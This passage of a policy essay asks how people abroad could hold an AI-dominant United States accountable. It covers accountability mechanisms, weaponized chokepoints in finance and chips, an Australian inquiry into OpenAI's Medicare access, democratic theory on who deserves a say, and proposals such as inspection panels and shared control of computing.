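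Arbel and Tokson may underestimate how long a lead could last. They concede that a self-improving system could gain advantages quickly, but they doubt it would grow fast enough to outrun competitors, because hardware and electricity are limited. If they are wrong, a country could also become dominant without fighting, by growing faster than the rest.

### Seven ways to demand an account

Grant and Keohane would call China's success over tariffs a negotiation constraint rather than accountability. Such a constraint limits a powerful state because the state needs something from others. Grant and Keohane separately identify seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics. The table's first two columns follow their scheme, and the other two apply it to the United States.

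| Mechanism | Who can demand an account | Could people abroad use it against the United States today? | What would a decisive AI lead change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical | A superior, from a subordinate | No | Nothing |
| Supervisory | States, from an organization they created | Only where the United States has accepted supervision | It could withdraw at less cost |
| Fiscal | A funder, from whoever it funds | No | Nothing |
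| Legal | Courts, from officials and agencies | Sometimes | Foreign courts would find it harder to enforce rulings |
| Market | Investors and consumers, mainly from firms | Yes, if they have money to withhold | Foreign money would matter less once AI had made the country rich |
| Peer | Other organizations or states | Sometimes, mostly allies | The hegemon would need less cooperation |
| Reputational | Peers and the wider public | Yes, but the penalty is uncertain | It would depend on whether the hegemon's citizens and leaders cared |

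People abroad have never been able to hold the United States to hierarchical or fiscal accountability, so an AI lead could not take either away from them. Money usually gives the United States power over others. Grant and Keohane illustrate fiscal accountability with the withholding of dues from the United Nations, which the United States has done repeatedly.

They describe the World Trade Organization (WTO) as the main exception to the rule that powerful states do not let others supervise them. Its rulings have helped large countries more than small ones. In 2005 Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, but the penalty it could impose was only $21 million a year, too little to change American policy. Brazil won a case against American cotton subsidies, which gave it the right to impose about $800 million in retaliation. The United States then paid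 Brazil's cotton industry $147 million a year for a time and another $300 million to end the dispute in 2014. Farmers in Mali and Burkina Faso had complained about the same subsidies, but their governments could not threaten retaliation on that scale.

The United States has since disabled much of this system. It blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's appeals body, which has had too few to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses a case can now leave it unresolved by appealing. The United States did this without a decisive lead in AI, so a hegemon that had agreed to supervision could presumably do the same.

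Markets have had more influence than Grant and Keohane expected in 2005, when they wrote that large and powerful states do not depend on markets. In April 2025, a week after Trump announced tariffs on almost every country, investors sold American government bonds and pushed up the cost of borrowing. Trump suspended most of the higher tariffs for 90 days and admitted that he had been watching the bond market. Foreigners own almost a third of the bonds that investors hold, so people abroad contributed to this pressure. But they were protecting their savings, and no comparable sale followed the missile strike on the school in Minab. Market pressure also comes from people with savings, who are seldom the people a powerful state harms most.

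The hegemon might depend most on foreign money while it was still building its lead, because datacentres are expensive. Turkel mentions that an Abu Dhabi fund, MGX, has joined Microsoft, Nvidia and others in a partnership to build AI infrastructure. Such a fund could set conditions before it invested, but it would have much less influence once the datacentres were running.

Grant and Keohane conclude that the only checks very powerful democracies consistently face are the judgement of their peers and damage to their reputation. Both failed in 2003, when France, Germany and Russia tried to deny legitimacy to the invasion of Iraq. Governments disagreed about what counted as legitimate, and foreign criticism did not turn most Americans against their leaders. A hegemon that needed fewer allies would have even less to fear from them.

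A hegemon's peers might also find nothing definite to condemn in its actions. In the January essay, Amodei worries that a country with powerful AI could take over others through surveillance and propaganda alone. There might be no clear moment when nuclear retaliation seemed appropriate and, for the same reason, no clear moment when other governments agreed to object.

### Dependence as a weapon

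Farrell and Newman explain how countries that depend on a shared network can become vulnerable to whoever controls its centre. A state in that position can read what passes through the network, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. The United States obtained SWIFT's data after the attacks of September 2001, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

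To use its control of a network's centre against other countries, a state also needs laws and agencies that can give orders to the companies there. The United States had these in finance, but on the internet it could collect data while lacking the legal means to make American companies cut other countries off. AI looks more like finance. Export controls let Washington decide who may buy advanced chips, and much of the world would use American models that run in American datacentres. A foreign hospital or ministry that relied on such a model could lose access overnight, and the US government might also be able to read what it had sent.

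The International Criminal Court has already experienced something similar. By the end of 2025 the Trump administration had sanctioned 11 of its judges and prosecutors over cases about Israeli and American conduct. The Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost access to his Microsoft email account and that banks in Britain had frozen his money. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court itself. One of the judges, Nicolas Guillou, told *Le Monde* that American companies such as Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts, although he is French and works in the Netherlands. The United States thus used sanctions to escape accountability to one of the few places where people abroad can bring a complaint against American officials.

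The court decided later that year to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. Farrell and Newman predict this sort of response, because states and organizations stay in a network only while its benefits to them outweigh its drawbacks. They agree with the political scientist Daniel Drezner that the greatest danger to American power would be the defection of its European allies, which could plausibly build alternatives. But alternatives can be very hard to build. In 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up a company to help their businesses trade with Iran without using dollars. It completed one transaction, a shipment of medical supplies, and closed in 2023.

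### The countries that make the chips

American allies also control things that the United States needs. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the great majority of those chips. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, supply most of the fast memory that AI processors use, and Japanese companies dominate the market for several essential chemicals. In *The Weaponized World Economy* (2025), Farrell and Newman warned Americans that other powers, not only allies, could now use chokepoints of their own. Farrell's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* cites a speech in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that China had "cornered the market" for rare earths.

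The Dutch position is unusually strong because ASML has no competitor and its machines contain more than 100,000 parts. Arbel and Tokson name lithography, along with stealth aircraft, as an exception to their claim that technological leads fade. Knowledge of how to train a model spreads through papers, software and people who change jobs, but building a lithography machine depends on factories, suppliers and skills that nobody has fully written down. An American lead in AI models might therefore fade sooner than the Dutch lead in lithography.

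So far allies have used this power mainly on America's behalf. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not renew ASML's licence to send one of its most advanced machines to China. During the Greenland crisis of January 2026, the European Union prepared tariffs but did not threaten to withhold lithography machines. The allies also depend on America. ASML makes the light source for its machines in San Diego, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American military protection. Taiwan could hardly punish the country it expects to help defend it against China.

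Allies would also have only a limited time to use this power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States would lose 10 units of value a year without access to Dutch machines and would need eight years to build its own. It would lose 80 units from a cut-off, so it should accept any Dutch demand that would harm it less than that. If AI engineers reduced the delay to two years, the loss would be only 20 units. The machines the United States had already bought would also keep working for some time, although they need regular servicing.

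Forethought, the research organization that studied AI-enabled coups, also examined whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. The argument depends on accelerating growth. When two economies grow at the same steady rate and one is a year behind, the ratio of their sizes stays constant. But suppose the leader's economy takes four years to double, then two, then one, then six months, then three months, and a second country starts from the same size and follows the same path a year later. After the leader's first doubling, its economy is about 1.2 times as large as the follower's. After the third it is twice as large, and after the fifth almost five times, even though the follower is still one year behind.

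If growth took this form, the hegemon could soon afford to replace its suppliers. It might be slowed by its need for huge quantities of minerals and energy, much of which would be in other countries, and by suppliers charging more as demand rose. The suppliers could also spend the income on catching up with the hegemon. Economic growth has never accelerated as in this example, and Arbel and Tokson's doubts about self-improving AI apply here too. But the example suggests that allies should ask for guarantees early, because their leverage might disappear within a few years of when they most needed it.

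### An Australian inquiry

In 2026, an Australian inquiry examined OpenAI's access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The inquiry was a small test of how much a parliament can do beyond its own borders. But it concerned an American company, which is much easier to question than the American government because it wants Australian customers and can have staff, contracts and property in the country.

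Australian parliamentary committees can summon witnesses and demand documents within the country, but they cannot force an executive in San Francisco to attend. A 1987 law lets Parliament fine a company up to A$25,000 for contempt, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Parliament's more serious power is to change the terms on which a company may do business in Australia, though companies sometimes resist. In February 2021, Facebook blocked news for its Australian users for about a week because of a bill that would make it pay publishers. It restored the news after the government agreed to amend the bill.

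The company's home government may also step in. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a digital services tax that would have fallen heavily on American technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax within days. Australia has no comparable way to question the American state itself. If an American intelligence agency had entered the Medicare portal, no Australian parliamentary committee could have summoned its director, and Australian courts would normally treat the United States as immune. Australia also belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States, so its government would have had strong reasons not to press the matter in public.

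### What are people abroad owed?

Bargaining power explains what people abroad can get, but not what they are entitled to. Many democratic theorists start from the all-affected principle, that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin defended a demanding version in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He began with the problem that a people cannot vote on who belongs to it, because it would first need to know who was allowed to vote. The all-affected principle offers an answer that does not depend on existing borders.

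The principle includes far more people than it first seems to. Whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, and that depends on who takes part. If only Americans vote on whether to bomb a country and they decide against it, nobody there is harmed, but its people still had an interest in the vote. Goodin concluded that the principle must include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which on most questions is nearly everyone in the world. Since a worldwide electorate is unlikely any time soon, he considered second-best alternatives, such as limiting what states may do to outsiders or making states compensate outsiders for harm.

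One objection is that being affected by a decision does not always give someone a right to a say in it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick gives the example of a woman who receives marriage proposals from four men. Her choice will deeply affect all of them, but none of them is entitled to a vote on it. Grant and Keohane make a similar point about petrol buyers and OPEC. Some theorists therefore prefer a narrower principle, that people should have a say over those who rule or coerce them. Arash Abizadeh used it in 2008 to argue that foreigners should have a say in a state's border controls, because those controls subject them to force.

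The narrower principle would exclude most people abroad today but might include many of them under an AI hegemon. Someone who pays more for petrol is not under American rule. But if the United States enforced safety norms on the rest of the world, as Aschenbrenner proposes, it could forbid a laboratory in Brazil from running an experiment and punish its staff if they disobeyed. It would then be governing those Brazilians on at least one question, and the usual democratic argument for giving people a vote would apply to them.

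In the main reply, *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (2012), Sarah Song argues that democracy needs a fixed group of people, because citizens can be political equals only if a state protects their rights and they trust one another enough to accept losing a vote. An electorate that changed with every decision would have no shared history and could not hold a government to its promises. Grant and Keohane cite a survey of 70 countries in the 1990s in which only 15 per cent of people identified primarily with their continent or the world. Song's argument is persuasive against a world election on American policy, but a state may still owe something to outsiders.

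Eyal Benvenisti takes a position between these two in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013). He compares modern states to families in a crowded apartment building, where what one family does at home constantly affects the neighbours. Each state still governs itself and may put its own people first, but it has a duty to hear the foreigners its decisions will affect, weigh their interests and give them reasons. It should also accommodate them when doing so leaves its own citizens no worse off. Under these duties, the American government would have owed the parents in Minab a hearing and an explanation, though the duties would not have stopped the United States from going to war with Iran.

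European empires often claimed to be trustees for colonized people they considered unfit to govern themselves, and Mill defended the East India Company's rule on similar grounds. Benvenisti's trustees, by contrast, do not govern outsiders, who keep their own states. That difference would become harder to maintain as the hegemon's power grew. Outsiders would have to trust a hegemon they could not remove, so they would still need some way to make it listen to them.

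### What form could a foreign voice take?

Foreigners already have a modest say in American regulation. Agencies must invite comments on many proposed regulations, and people abroad may submit them. Grant and Keohane suggest similar procedures for decisions that affect people across borders. But an agency can reject a comment if it gives an adequate reason, and the American rules exempt military and foreign affairs, where people abroad have the most at stake. Congress could narrow that exemption for AI systems that the government uses on people abroad, at least outside urgent military operations.

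The World Bank offers a stronger model. Since 1993, people who think a Bank project has harmed or will harm them have been able to ask an independent Inspection Panel to investigate whether the Bank broke its own rules. The first complaint came from Nepalis about a large dam, Arun III, and in 1995 the Bank withdrew from the project. The panel cannot award compensation, and the Bank's directors can reject its findings, but it lets people with no vote in the Bank start an inquiry that the Bank has to answer. A similar panel for AI could investigate a strike, a sanction or a surveillance programme at the request of people abroad, and publish its findings by a fixed date.

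Allies could also ask to share physical control of AI. Between 1959 and 1963 Britain hosted 60 American-designed Thor missiles, and a launch required one key from a British officer and another from an American. A similar arrangement might place part of the hegemon's computing power in allied countries and require a local official's consent for specified military uses. This would check the hegemon without making it accountable, and it would fail if the hegemon could do the same work in a datacentre at home.

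A country on its way to dominance might agree to such limits for several reasons. It would still need chips, money and electricity from its allies. It would also want to dissuade rivals from sabotage or a desperate attack, which Aschenbrenner expects them to consider. And it might accept limits to make its leadership easier for others to tolerate, as earlier victors did in Ikenberry's account. All of these reasons would weaken once its lead was secure.

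The hegemon would be more likely to keep the arrangement if ending it would hurt some of its own citizens. The World Bank created its panel partly because members of the US Congress, under pressure from environmental groups, threatened to withhold money. A hegemon would have no outside funder to make such a threat, but its legislature could make part of the military's AI budget depend on cooperation with the new panel. American AI companies might support that condition if foreign customers would otherwise refuse to rely on their systems. Allies could also refuse to supply the next generation of chipmaking machines until the arrangement was set by statute instead of executive order. A later president would then need a majority in Congress to repeal it.
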